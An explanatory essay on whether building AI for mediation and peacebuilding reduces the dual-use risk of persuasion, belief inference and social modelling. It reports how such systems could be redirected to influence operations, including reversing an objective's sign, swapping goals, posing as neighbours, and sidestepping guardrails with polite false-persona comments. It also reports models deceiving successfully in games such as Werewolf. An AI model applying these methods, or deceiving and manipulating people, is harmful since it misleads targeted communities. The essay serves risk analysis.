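# Does a benevolent application area reduce the dual-use risk of general AI capabilities?

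## What the question asks

A dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses. AI systems that mediate disputes or offer therapy depend on being able to persuade people, work out what they believe, and predict how a group will react. Propagandists and armed forces want the same social abilities. The question is whether building such a system for a good purpose makes those abilities less dangerous.

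### Two assistants

Suppose two villages are quarrelling over a river. A mediator gives an AI assistant the notes from private talks with each side. The assistant works out that the upstream village fears losing its harvest in a dry year, while the downstream village fears that any concession will become permanent. It drafts a proposal for a one-season trial in which both sides measure the flow, and the mediator sends the same text to both villages.

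Now suppose someone wants the quarrel to continue. Their assistant reads what the villagers post online, finds the same two fears, and drafts a separate message for each side. An account posing as a neighbour tells upstream readers that the other village plans to drain the river in the next drought. Another tells downstream readers that temporary concessions never end.

Both assistants carry out these steps:

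- read what people have said or written;
- infer what each side wants and fears;
- predict how each side will take a given wording;
- write the message;
- choose the moment to send it, and revise after the reply.

The differences lie elsewhere:

- The mediator wants an agreement and the operator wants a rift.
- The villagers know that they are talking to a mediator. They do not know who runs the false accounts.
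- The mediator's text has to be acceptable to both sides at once, whereas the operator can tell each side something different.
- The operator is free to lie.
- A mediator reads the draft before it goes out, and answers to both parties for it.

Of these, only writing one text that suits both sides requires much extra skill from the model. The rest depend on instructions, data and supervision. The operator has some needs of its own, such as a supply of fake accounts that platforms do not detect, but those are not social abilities.

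Researchers have already built much of the mediator's half. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) describes a system that holds the private talk a mediator has with each party before the parties meet. A prediction module scores the person on eleven points, including priorities, emotional state and competitiveness. A dialogue module uses the scores to steer the conversation, a critic module checks each message before it is sent, and a summary module writes a report for the human mediator. In the first trial, 38 students prepared for an invented quarrel between housemates over chores, guests and quiet hours, 20 of them with the AI and 18 with professional mediators. The system's error in estimating the students' preferences was 36% lower than the mediators' (a root-mean-square error of 0.61 against 0.95). Because the sample was small and the dispute mild, the result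 is better evidence that the inference step can be automated than that it would work in a war.

Other projects cover the remaining steps. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) splits the calming of online quarrels into "judgment", where a model assesses the fairness and emotions of a conversation, and "steering", where it writes messages that move the participants toward a resolution. *CC-Mediation* (2026) tests language models as mediators between speakers from different cultures. In one set-up, the model reads a whole dialogue, picks the single turn at which stepping in would help most, and writes about one sentence to say then. An operator could use a description of either method almost unchanged.

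The operator's half is harder to document because operators hide. The best-known account comes from the leaked papers of GoLaxy, a Beijing company. Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents* makes them available in a public archive at Vanderbilt University. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, the 399 pages describe collecting people's posts, building a psychological profile of each target, and having a language model run a false persona tailored to that person. GoLaxy denied the account. Company papers may also oversell a product, so they are better evidence of what the firm wanted than of what it achieved. Military planners want something similar. *AI in Support of StratCom Capabilities*, from the NATO-accredited research centre NATO StratCom COE, puts audience analysis first among the functions of psychological operations staff. It predicts that such operations will be more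 effective with AI that tailors messages to individual psychological profiles.

### Definitions

In export control, "dual-use" refers to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. For example, film crews use image intensifiers to record elephants at night and soldiers use them to see in the dark, so governments require a licence to export the better ones. The term also has a wider meaning, which covers any technology with both beneficial and harmful uses. IPIE's *The Double-Edged Sword of AI in Peacebuilding* (2025), a statement from an international panel of scientists that reviewed 600 documents, calls AI "fundamentally a dual-use technology" in this wider sense. Its examples of harm are disinformation, repression and the surveillance of civilians. The wider sense is more useful for discussing social abilities, because a marketing firm can run an influence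 operation as well as a ministry of defence can.

A general capability is an ability that serves many tasks, such as working out what a person fears, rather than a feature of one product, such as a form for recording housemates' chores. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, and notes that developers often adapt them to particular domains. An application area is one such domain, for instance therapy or mediation. The stated purpose is what a developer, user or state declares a system to be for. The declaration may be binding, as in a contract that bars other uses, or it may be only a sentence on a website. Transfer means taking a capability, method or data set out of its application area and using it in another.

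Persuasion means using communication, fair or unfair, to change what someone believes or does. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. The mediator in the river dispute persuades without manipulating if the proposal is honest and the villages can weigh it, whereas the operator manipulates. Belief inference means working out what another person knows, believes or wants, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Social modelling means simulating or predicting how people and groups will react to one another and to an intervention. An influence operation is an organised, often covert effort to shape a target population's beliefs or conduct.

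Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then shape its behavior with further training, called post-training. One form of post-training is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model on a narrow data set, such as transcripts of mediation. A guardrail is meant to stop a model or service from helping with harmful uses. It can be a trained tendency to refuse certain requests or a filter that blocks them. When a developer publishes a model with open weights, anyone can download its parameters and run or modify it without the developer's involvement. They can also train away its guardrails, and the developer can't cut off their access by closing an account.

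### What AI now does for mediators

Current reports describe a field with many plans and fewer working tools. Dialogue Action's *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025), based on consultations with mediators, officials and technology companies, gives the longest list of uses, some of which already exist. The peacebuilding network ALLMEP used the platforms Remesh and Pol.is to run an AI-guided dialogue among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, which identified where the two communities agreed and disagreed. Researchers have assembled data sets of recent peace agreements, from which mediators can borrow wording on subjects such as power sharing.

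Many of the other uses are only proposed. AI could identify the influential people in each party and those who might wreck a deal, or write messages tailored to different audiences. It could simulate a policy's effects before anyone adopts it, and act as a "digital twin" of an opposing negotiator for practice. It could also search local radio reports in a country like Yemen for signs of a broken ceasefire, and direct satellites to look. Ceasefire monitoring has little to do with persuasion, but an influence operation could use the map of potential spoilers, the tailored messages and the simulated opponent almost as described. Dialogue Action itself compares simulated peace scenarios to military wargaming.

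Mediation organisations are cautious about giving AI the central work of mediation. In *AI and the Future of Mediation*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds recommend that mediators keep control of the process and begin with a narrow pilot, a tool for simulating scenarios. They drew on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts, whose chief worries were trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. CMI (2025), a peace mediation organisation, helped run a workshop on a code of conduct for AI in peacebuilding. OKFN's *A Peace Negotiator's Guide to AI* (2026) announced an online course for staff of bodies such as the UN, the African Union and the EU, and quoted Miloš Strugar, a UN mediation adviser, as saying that conflict resolution needs "superior human intelligence."

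The parties to a conflict have the same tools as the mediators. According to the Ukrainian news report 24 Канал's *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026), Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy, told a Moscow conference in November 2026 that he uses AI to analyse drafts of a peace deal with Ukraine. He said a user can ask it how to make the agreement better reflect Russia's position. This is ordinary negotiation, not an influence operation, but it is an awkward case for sorting users by field because the user is working on a peace deal and wants one side to come out ahead.

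### Reduces risk compared with what?

People who say a good purpose reduces a capability's risk may be making any of three comparisons, and the answer can depend on which one they mean.

Compared with building the same capability for a harmful field, building it for a good purpose almost certainly reduces the risk. A team that builds a profiling tool for a propaganda agency gives it to a harmful user immediately and tailors it to harmful use, while a team that builds one for mediators does neither. But a foundation deciding whether to fund a mediation assistant is seldom choosing between that and a propaganda tool, so this comparison does little to inform its decision.

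A stricter comparison is with not building the system at all. Any misuse that the system makes possible then counts against it, and a good purpose can at best reduce that extra misuse to zero. A mediation tool therefore makes the world safer than no tool only if it prevents more harm than it enables. That may well be true of a tool that helps to end wars, but showing it requires evidence about results in real disputes. Bergen and Kraus, for instance, measured how prepared the students felt right after an eight-to-ten-minute conversation, and did not follow them into a negotiation.

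The third comparison is with building the capability for no particular field, as when a company makes its general chatbot better at reading people. Because the capability is the same in both cases, this comparison isolates the effect of the purpose. It also depends on whether a project uses an existing capability or creates a new one. Bergen and Kraus ran every language module on GPT-4o, an existing OpenAI model, and did not fine-tune it. They contributed a method and some prompts but gave the model no new ability. If a laboratory trained a new model to infer beliefs and justified the work by its value to mediators, it would be creating the ability, and there would be a much stronger case for asking whether the purpose offers any protection.

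### Added risk

Added risk is the expected harm that would not have occurred if the system had not been built. For deliberate misuse, a product of four factors gives a rough measure of it:

*added risk = chance that a harmful user gets access × chance that adaptation succeeds × harm if it does × share of that harm that would not have happened anyway*

Each factor takes the ones before it as given, so the chance of adaptation is the chance for a user who already has access. Take a mediation assistant with the following invented numbers. A harmful user has a 20% chance of getting hold of it and, having done so, a 50% chance of turning it to their own ends. Success would cause 1,000 units of harm, on whatever scale one likes, and 10% of that harm would not have happened without this particular system. Then

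0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 10 units.

The last factor in the formula already accounts for the comparison with not building the system. For the other two comparisons, we calculate the product for each version of the system and take the difference. The formula leaves out benefits and accidents. Bergen and Kraus, for example, warn that a summary may misrepresent a party's interests, which can cause harm even without a hostile user.

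The four main views are different guesses about how a good purpose affects the factors. On the first, it hardly changes them. On the second, the field itself shifts them toward good outcomes. On the third, they change only when someone enforces the purpose. On the fourth, a helping role increases some of them.

Access is the factor that a purpose can most plainly change. If the developer serves only accredited mediators and checks who they are, the 20% might fall to 5%, and the product to 2.5 units. If the developer publishes the weights so that poor mediation centres can use them for free, access rises to 100% and the product to 50 units, although the purpose is the same. Dialogue Action argues that both parties to a conflict should have full access to the data behind any tool they share, since secrecy breeds distrust, so the people with most reason to misuse a mediation tool may be among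 its proper users. Users can also evade access rules. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators in China, where the company does not offer its models, who reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks.

How easily a system can be adapted to a harmful purpose depends on which part of it holds the good one. In Bergen and Kraus's assistant, that is largely the prompts, which are easy to rewrite. The first version affirmed what users said in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the human mediators' rate, and the students who used it attached slightly more importance to the disputed issues afterwards. New instructions to the dialogue and critic modules lowered the rate to 16.8% in a second group of 22 students. This was an improvement, but an operator who wanted to harden people's positions could edit the same instructions to do so.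 Post-training and guardrails may make adaptation harder. In the case that OpenAI reported, the models refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident, but the same group of accounts obtained comments written in the voices of ordinary Americans complaining about electricity prices, since a guardrail against abuse does not catch a polite comment under a false name. Determined users can also get past guardrails. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts.

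The size of the harm depends on the information a system holds as well as its capabilities. An assistant that mediates quarrels over chores holds little that an enemy would want. One that has interviewed both sides of a civil war holds a record of what each negotiator fears and might concede, which a thief could use without adapting anything. But access and competent text do not guarantee an effect. Most of the campaign posts that OpenAI traced drew little or no engagement, and the company found no sign that the campaigns had spread beyond their own accounts.

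The last factor, the share of harm that would not have happened anyway, may be the smallest for most systems built on existing models. The *International AI Safety Report* update judged that open-weight models lag less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and IISD's summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues notes that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent or trace. OpenAI says China's strategy for covert online operations favours Chinese open-weight models that operators run locally. One more mediation assistant built on a general model changes very little for such operators, so its good purpose has very little risk left to reduce. The share would be far larger for a system that could do something no available model could, such as reliably predicting how a whole population would respond to a message. A good purpose does not by itself change this share, but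 it could indirectly raise it by drawing money and talent to a capability that nobody would otherwise have built so soon.

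## The case that a good purpose gives little protection

People who hold this view do not accuse peacebuilders of bad faith. Their argument concerns the abilities themselves:

1. Helping people resolve a conflict requires understanding them, communicating credibly and making commitments.
2. Coercion and deception require the same abilities.
3. The abilities keep no record of the purpose for which someone developed them.
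4. So a good purpose leaves the risk nearly unchanged.

Much of the argument comes from people who want AI to promote cooperation. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field of research on AI that helps people and machines improve their joint welfare. They listed "coercive capabilities" among its possible downsides but still thought it worth pursuing. *Back-fire Risks*, a course unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, raises the same concern. It states that "essentially all the capabilities that provide influence over others" are dual-use, including influence over what others learn, what they do and how they understand the world.

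### Does resolving a conflict take these abilities?

Dafoe and colleagues name four "cooperative capabilities": understanding, communication, commitment and the building of institutions such as norms and legal systems. Settling the river dispute takes at least the first three. The mediator has to know what each village fears, both villages have to believe what the mediator tells them, and the downstream village has to be confident that a one-season trial will end after one season. An AI assistant has to propose a commitment that both sides will trust, although it does not make the commitment itself.

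The abilities to judge a quarrel and to steer it also seem to be linked. When Li and colleagues tested models on online quarrels, the models that were better at judging were also better at steering. The researchers inferred that both tasks rely on "shared reasoning and empathy-related capabilities". This correlation may only mean that stronger models do most things better, but then the ability would be even more general, which would support the argument equally well.

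Theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think, is not always needed or useful. In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney (2026) points out that simulated agents that follow a few fixed rules and model nobody's thoughts can still coordinate and fight. Gurney also describes a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that built AI coaches with theory of mind for search-and-rescue teams. The teams could do well without much social interaction, so the coaches' theory of mind was of little use. In Gurney's model, inferring what others think is useful only when the parties know different things, and mainly when an agent cannot calculate the best move directly.

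Serious mediation meets both conditions, since mediators hold private talks because the parties conceal things from each other. But the argument does not apply to some peace tools, such as software that detects ceasefire violations.

### Do coercion and deception take them too?

Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as getting something from another party through threats or force, and they consider how each ability could help a coercer. Understanding others reveals a target's weaknesses. Learning to communicate with people whose interests partly conflict with one's own means learning to send messages they take as honest and to tell when theirs are not, and both skills help a coercer. The ability to commit makes threats more credible as well as promises, since "we will withdraw if you sign" and "we will shell the town if you don't" both fail if the other side thinks the speaker is bluffing.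 Even insight into how institutions work can help a ruler who wants obedience.

Cooperation often depends on some coercion, which makes the two harder to separate. A contract works partly because each side accepts a penalty for breaking it, and an assistant that knew nothing about penalties would be poor at drafting a ceasefire. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that social norms cannot function without sanctioning, the ability to punish strategically, and that extortion relies on it too.

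Some evidence from psychology and simulation suggests that theory of mind can help an agent gain an advantage over others as well as cooperate with them. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, reports favourable findings, such as that children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops. But in studies of school bullying, "ringleader" bullies had better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the children who defended the victims. In simulated negotiations, agents scored higher the more "orders of intentionality" they could handle, up to five. An order is one mental state in a chain, so "I think you believe that she knows" has three, and most people can handle no more than about five. Street expects that governments could use such an advantage in diplomatic talks and that scammers could use it on their victims.

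The difficulty can arise within a single mediation. Street gives the example of an assistant that helps negotiate a deal by finding the right moment, or the right audience, to raise a contentious point. This may build trust, but it may also let one party keep an awkward fact from the people most likely to object. Street writes that the line between helpful and harmful assistance here "is fine, and could quickly blur."

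Deliberate deception depends on theory of mind even more directly, because a deceiver has to understand that someone else can hold a false belief and then plan to produce one. A survey, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), collects early tests of whether language models can do this. GPT-4 could carry out deception strategies, while an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. In Hoodwinked, a game in which players try to identify a killer, GPT-4 escaped more often as the killer than smaller models did. In Werewolf, a similar game, a system built on GPT-4 won as often as humans did when playing the deceptive role. The survey leaves open whether size, data or training methods explain the improvement. These are old models playing games, but the results suggest that the ability to deceive can come with general improvements that nobody made for that purpose.

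The overlap is real, but a coercer also needs some means of carrying out a threat, and a mediation assistant does not supply weapons. Some skills may also favour cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues suggest "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody, as an example, because listeners can ignore a channel that does not benefit them. This protection depends on knowing what the channel is, so it does much less for a villager who mistakes the operator of a false account for a neighbour.

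### Do the abilities keep a trace of their purpose?

Gurney's model gives a reason to think that a good purpose offers little protection. It separates an agent's picture of another mind from the policy for acting on it, and scores the picture by "epistemic accuracy", or how well it matches what the other party thinks. This measure is the same in conflict, coordination and cooperation. If an assistant correctly works out that the upstream village fears a dry year, the estimate is equally accurate for the mediator and the operator. The model is still a theory, and Gurney has not yet tested it in simulation.

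*Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a working persuasive agent that infers a person's desires and beliefs and then picks one of nine techniques. The techniques draw partly on motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps clients find their own reasons to change. One technique is to reflect a person's feelings back, as in "It sounds like you're feeling overwhelmed right now." The goal of the conversation is an input. The system codes the person's desire as −1 if they reject the goal, 0 if they hesitate and 1 if they accept it, and a turn succeeds if their desire moves toward the goal. This coding works the same way whether the goal is to get someone to exercise outdoors or to take out a bad loan.

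Six volunteers talked to the agent about product purchases, community activities and matters that called for empathy. Annotators found the agent more persuasive than GPT-5 in 43% of cases and GPT-5 more persuasive in 26%, although the agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model with open weights. The annotators judged the text, so these results do not show that anyone changed their mind for long.

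The experiment also provides some evidence against the premise. The agent's advantage was smallest in the empathetic conversations, which Ma and colleagues attribute to their data, mostly about products and community activities. Training data can therefore affect what an agent does well, and one that learned from mediation transcripts might be somewhat worse at propaganda than at mediation. But the effect was weak enough that the agent still beat its rivals at empathy. It would also be easy to remove, because the agent looks up its examples in a separate store of about 400 dialogues, which a new owner could replace.

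Post-training can affect a system more deeply by adding guardrails, but developers can add these to a system with any purpose, or leave them out.

In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) propose classifying research on deceptive AI by what it could enable, regardless of what the researcher intends, just as biology laboratories set precautions by what a pathogen can do. Their scheme rates a project on five dimensions, including how severe, reversible and widespread the harm could be, and the worst rating determines which of four levels of safeguards applies. At the upper two levels, anyone who develops a deceptive capability must also develop ways to detect and mitigate it.

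In Starace and colleagues' main example of transfer, a computer-controlled game character that wins a player's trust in order to mislead them works on the same principles as a fraudster. They base this on a review of 18 papers, which found that harmless and harmful applications shared training methods and objective functions. This is good evidence that a method could transfer, but weaker evidence that fraudsters have actually borrowed from games.

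### Reversing the sign

When a system's goal is a number to be maximised, turning it to the opposite goal can take a single change. Suppose a program scores each draft for the river dispute by adding up the approval it predicts from the two villages:

- a one-season trial with shared measurements: 12
- a month's delay: 1
- closing the upstream village's sluices for good: −15

A search for the highest score returns the trial. If someone puts a minus sign in front of the score, the values become −12, −1 and 15, and the same search, using the same information about the villages, returns the closure. In general, maximising −*f* is the same as minimising *f*, so a program that is better at distinguishing good outcomes from bad ones is also better at finding the bad ones.

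The best-known case comes from drug discovery, where the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had software that proposed new molecules and penalised those it predicted to be toxic. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an arms control conference in Switzerland invited the company to speak about misuse. To prepare, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reversed that one function so that the software rewarded toxicity. Within hours it had generated 40,000 candidate molecules, though nobody made any of them. The researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health, and wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us". Their good purpose had not made the software harder to redirect, and it may have kept them from noticing the danger.

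Researchers disagree about how much the exercise proved. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, says it showed that the software was easy to redirect, but not that the molecules were toxic, since nobody tested them. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", given how many such weapons already exist. That objection concerns the last factor in the formula for added risk, the share of harm that would not have happened anyway. It can be right even if the software was as easy to redirect as Urbina's team reported.

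An earlier reversal happened by accident. OpenAI's researchers were training a language model on human ratings, for instance to continue a text with positive sentiment, and they reported the episode in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The training pursued roughly this objective:

*rating − penalty for straying from natural language*

Without the penalty, a model can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Then someone reorganised the code and introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug changed the sign of the penalty too, and the combined effect was a model that pursued

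*−rating − penalty for straying from natural language.*

The model therefore wrote fluent text that the raters would hate. Their instructions told them to give very low ratings to sexually explicit passages, so the model learned to write only those, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that any rater could stop the training.

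Today the scorer is often a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers which one people prefer. Its preferences can therefore be reversed without changing the code. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs from one domain, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. The model's preferences then reversed in seven other domains as well. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model underlying the reward model.

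The analogy with persuasion is weak in several places. A program can search only for what its score measures, and while the chemists had software that could predict toxicity, nobody has a comparably good score for a lasting change of belief. In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) relied on debate coaches and AI judges to rate their system, DeepDebater, which won 85% of 20 simulated debates. But the researchers caution that what expert judges prefer may not match what persuades ordinary people or changes their beliefs for long.

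Reversing a mediator's goal would also not quite give an operator what they want, because a message that minimises approval offends everyone, and the villagers would throw it away. Any reader would likewise have seen at once that something was wrong with the output of OpenAI's reversed model. Propaganda has to keep most of what makes a mediator's message work, including its tact and attention to the reader's fears, and change only the conclusion it leads the reader to. An operator would therefore enter a new goal, which the agent of Ma and colleagues accepts as an ordinary input, rather than reverse the old one. So the analogy exaggerates how readily a reversed search would find the worst outcomes in persuasion, but not how easy such a system is to redirect.

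A poison also acts on anyone exposed to it, while a message's effect depends on who reads it and who they think sent it. Chemistry cannot show how far a persuasive system built to inform people can also mislead them, so that question needs experiments on persuasion.

### Does the purpose change who gets the system?

Even if all three premises hold, they do not quite show that a good purpose leaves the risk nearly unchanged. They concern how easily someone can adapt a system, but a developer can also lower the added risk by restricting access to the system without changing its abilities. The argument therefore also needs the premise that a good purpose seldom leads developers to restrict access.

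Many recent papers that describe persuasive or conflict-reading agents include an ethics statement. These statements commonly declare a helpful purpose, acknowledge that the work is dual-use, and recommend that other people be careful. Ma and colleagues intend their agent for "pro-social applications" but recognise that others could use it for deceptive marketing. They recommend that deployed systems disclose that they are AI, with strict safeguards in finance and politics. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) names tutoring and counselling as uses, and scams and political persuasion as risks. It advises that applications avoid human names and avatars. An honest company might follow that advice, but an operator who poses as a neighbour will not. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of why language models persuade people, the researchers warn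 that developers could use the findings to target particular groups for harmful ends, and "advise against such efforts".

Other teams leave safeguards or ethical analysis for later. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) includes a design in which a human operator approves every message before it is sent, but lists building it as future work. *MA²P* (2026), which presents education and counselling as benefits of its persuasive agents, reports that the researchers did limit their work by avoiding political persuasion and testing only on simulated people. But they plan to release the code, prompts and knowledge base, with documentation on appropriate use, and they encourage later researchers to add safeguards. Gurney notes the dual-use potential of "conflict-optimized mentalizing" but postpones the ethical analysis until there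 are real systems to examine.

Licences go a little further. *CC-Mediation* warns that someone could repurpose a mediation model "for manipulation against the addressee's interests", and releases its data and code under a research licence. *DialToM* (2026) tests how well models forecast the course of a conversation, using material from counselling, emotional support and charity appeals. The paper identifies personalised micro-targeting and targeted disinformation as possible misuses, and releases the test as a non-commercial tool for auditing models. These terms could deter a marketing firm with lawyers, but they would do little to deter a covert operator, and a ministry's propaganda office may not count as commercial.

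Roush and colleagues write that capabilities like DeepDebater's are of "unique interest" to intelligence agencies, militaries and governments. They describe how someone could combine such a system with user profiles and flood online forums with well-sourced rebuttals. They also publish all the code and encourage readers to run it on their own computers, for one to three dollars per debate.

A few teams do build in safeguards. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models tailor persuasion to a person's character, filters out risky or highly sensitive topics and scores models partly on whether they respect social norms. These safeguards cover the test itself, but they don't stop a developer from using the scores to improve a persuasive model and then applying it to topics the filter would have removed.

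Papers on mediation sometimes raise other reasonable concerns but leave out hostile use. Bergen and Kraus list over-reliance on summaries and use without a human mediator. The ethics statement of *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) covers bias and the parties' right to decide for themselves. The ethics statement of *SoCRATES* (2026), a test for AI mediators, covers anonymity and annotators' pay. Hostile use may be hard to notice for people working on a helpful project, as it was for the drug company.

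Military interest in this research is also real. The US Army Research Office sponsored *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025), which compares how AI agents and people behave in disputes. Sponsorship does not show that the army has used the results in an operation, and armies have peaceful reasons to study conflict resolution. The paper discusses two risks, inaccurate simulation and the emotions that conflict can arouse in users.

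Most of these papers add little to models that an operator could already use, so individually they are not very dangerous. But their good purpose seldom limits who can use the work, and where it does, the limit is usually a licence that a covert user can ignore.

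## The case that the field of application favours good uses

An ability that helps both mediators and extortionists can still do more good than harm if many people have it and mostly use it to reach agreements. Dafoe and colleagues warn that cooperative skills can help a coercer, but they also defend the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial", according to which large, widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to improve overall welfare. If they are right, a laboratory that works on mediation can expect to do good on balance, even though it can't avoid also developing skills that are useful for coercion.

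### Three arguments for the hypothesis

Dafoe and colleagues define cooperation as improving joint welfare, so better cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate. Harm to outsiders is a second-order effect. For example, reputation systems on the dark web help criminals trust one another, and bidders in an auction can collude at the seller's expense. Dafoe and colleagues think the direct gains will often outweigh such harms if cooperative skill spreads widely, but they leave open how often.

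Some of these harms are severe. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how AI could help violent non-state groups that might work together but fear exposure and struggle to find or verify partners. According to the paper, attacks would likely become more frequent, and possibly worse if groups combine their strengths, though the share that succeed would probably not rise. Such groups would fully meet the definition of cooperation, and their victims would be the outsiders. Developers also can't easily build a tool that serves only the good kind of cooperation because, as the Cooperative AI Foundation notes, no clear technical line separates cooperation from collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) lists this "boundary problem" among the open challenges in policing AI agents that trade with one another.

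The second argument is that when both sides get better at coercion, their gains tend to cancel out. If both villages in the river dispute get better at making threats, neither can extract much more than before. Cooperative gains add up, and each side has a reason to help the other become a better partner. Dafoe and colleagues say the argument works best for coercion that moves wealth from one party to another without destroying any.

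Dafoe and colleagues also appeal to history. Single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, and tribes to cities and then to states, so large cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic or quarrelsome ones. This is the weakest of the arguments, because a structure can succeed without being good for its members or neighbours, as when an empire grows by conquest. Dafoe and colleagues themselves think that competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions, and that it may therefore be hard to train cooperative skill without also training coercive skill.

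### When only one side has the tool

The cancellation argument is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose each village starts with one unit of cooperative skill and one unit of coercive skill. Each unit of cooperative skill, whichever village has it, adds 4 to what the two gain from sharing the river, and they split that equally. Each unit of coercive skill lets a village take 3 from the other. A village's payoff is then

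*2 × (own cooperative skill + other's cooperative skill) + 3 × (own coercive skill − other's coercive skill)*

Without an AI assistant, each village gets 2 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 4. The assistant adds one unit of each skill to any village that has it.

| Who has the assistant | Upstream | Downstream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither village | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Both villages | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Upstream only | 9 | 3 | 12 |

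When both villages have the assistant, the extra coercive skill cancels and everyone's payoff doubles. When only the upstream village has it, the total still rises, but the downstream village ends up worse off than if nobody had built the assistant. The upstream village also does better as the sole owner (9) than when both have the assistant (8), so it has a reason to keep the assistant to itself. In this model, the owner prefers to be the only one with the assistant exactly when its monopoly harms the other side, which happens when a unit of coercive skill takes more than half of what a unit of cooperative skill adds. Wide access is therefore least likely to come about by itself in the cases where a monopoly does harm.

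Economists have found a similar incentive between states. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model two countries that divide their resources between arms and production, where one country has more advanced technology. In the model, the leader has an incentive to block the transfer of dual-use technology when its lead is large, output is poorly protected from seizure, and the other country has limited capacity to absorb advanced technology.

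Cancellation also fails if coercion destroys value instead of moving it. Suppose both villages have the assistant, and each uses its extra coercive skill to wreck 5 units' worth of the other's sluices while gaining nothing. Each then gets 8 − 5 = 3, less than the 4 it began with. Dafoe and colleagues reply that destructive abilities often cancel through deterrence. They note that nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive, because the states that own them have been careful with one another. If each village holds back for fear of retaliation, both keep their 8 units. But a village can retaliate only if it knows who attacked it, so the deterrence argument applies poorly to influence operations, where the attacker poses as a neighbour.

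Experiments with AI negotiators partly support the one-sided result. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 earned $931 when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, which earned only $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) set six sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 against one another, and the larger ones got better deals both as buyers and as sellers. But that experiment was zero-sum, so any gain for one side had to be a loss for the other.

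A third study, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), points the other way. Researchers told some negotiating models what the other side wanted. When only the seller knew, the buyer's score rose by about 0.07, the seller's fell slightly, and the two together did better. This happened because the sellers understood the buyers' priorities but made concessions without asking for anything in return. A more capable model might not make that mistake, so the result is only weak evidence that better belief inference will keep benefiting both sides.

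### Abilities that may favour cooperation

Even if most social abilities help coercers, some may help them less than they help everyone else. Dafoe and colleagues suggest several candidates, each with a feature that makes coercion harder.

Cheap talk is easy to ignore, and it becomes less effective as the parties' interests diverge. If a village knew that a correspondent wanted only to harm it, it would have no reason to believe anything they wrote. But lies can be hard to detect. A villager who reads that the other side plans to drain the river in the next drought cannot check until the drought comes. And ignoring a threat doesn't protect the village if the sender can carry it out.

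Multilateral commitments have a different safeguard, which is consent. A commitment device prevents a party from breaking its word or penalises it for doing so. A unilateral device lets one party bind itself without the others' consent. The upstream village could, for example, install a lock that automatically shuts off the water unless the other village pays. A multilateral device, such as a contract, takes effect only when every party agrees, so the target of a threat can refuse to sign. This veto gives less protection to a party that signs under duress and none to outsiders, so members of a cartel can still use a contract to bind themselves.

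Restricting AI systems to multilateral commitments would also rule out some valuable unilateral ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players would both do better by cooperating, but each gains by betraying the other whatever the other does. If one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other's best choice is to cooperate. The ability to make binding conditional promises also makes conditional threats credible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of ransomware, which works better if the hacker can guarantee to restore the victim's files after payment. It also describes the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which would guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership were incapacitated. This made retaliation credible but left little chance to stop a launch after a false alarm.

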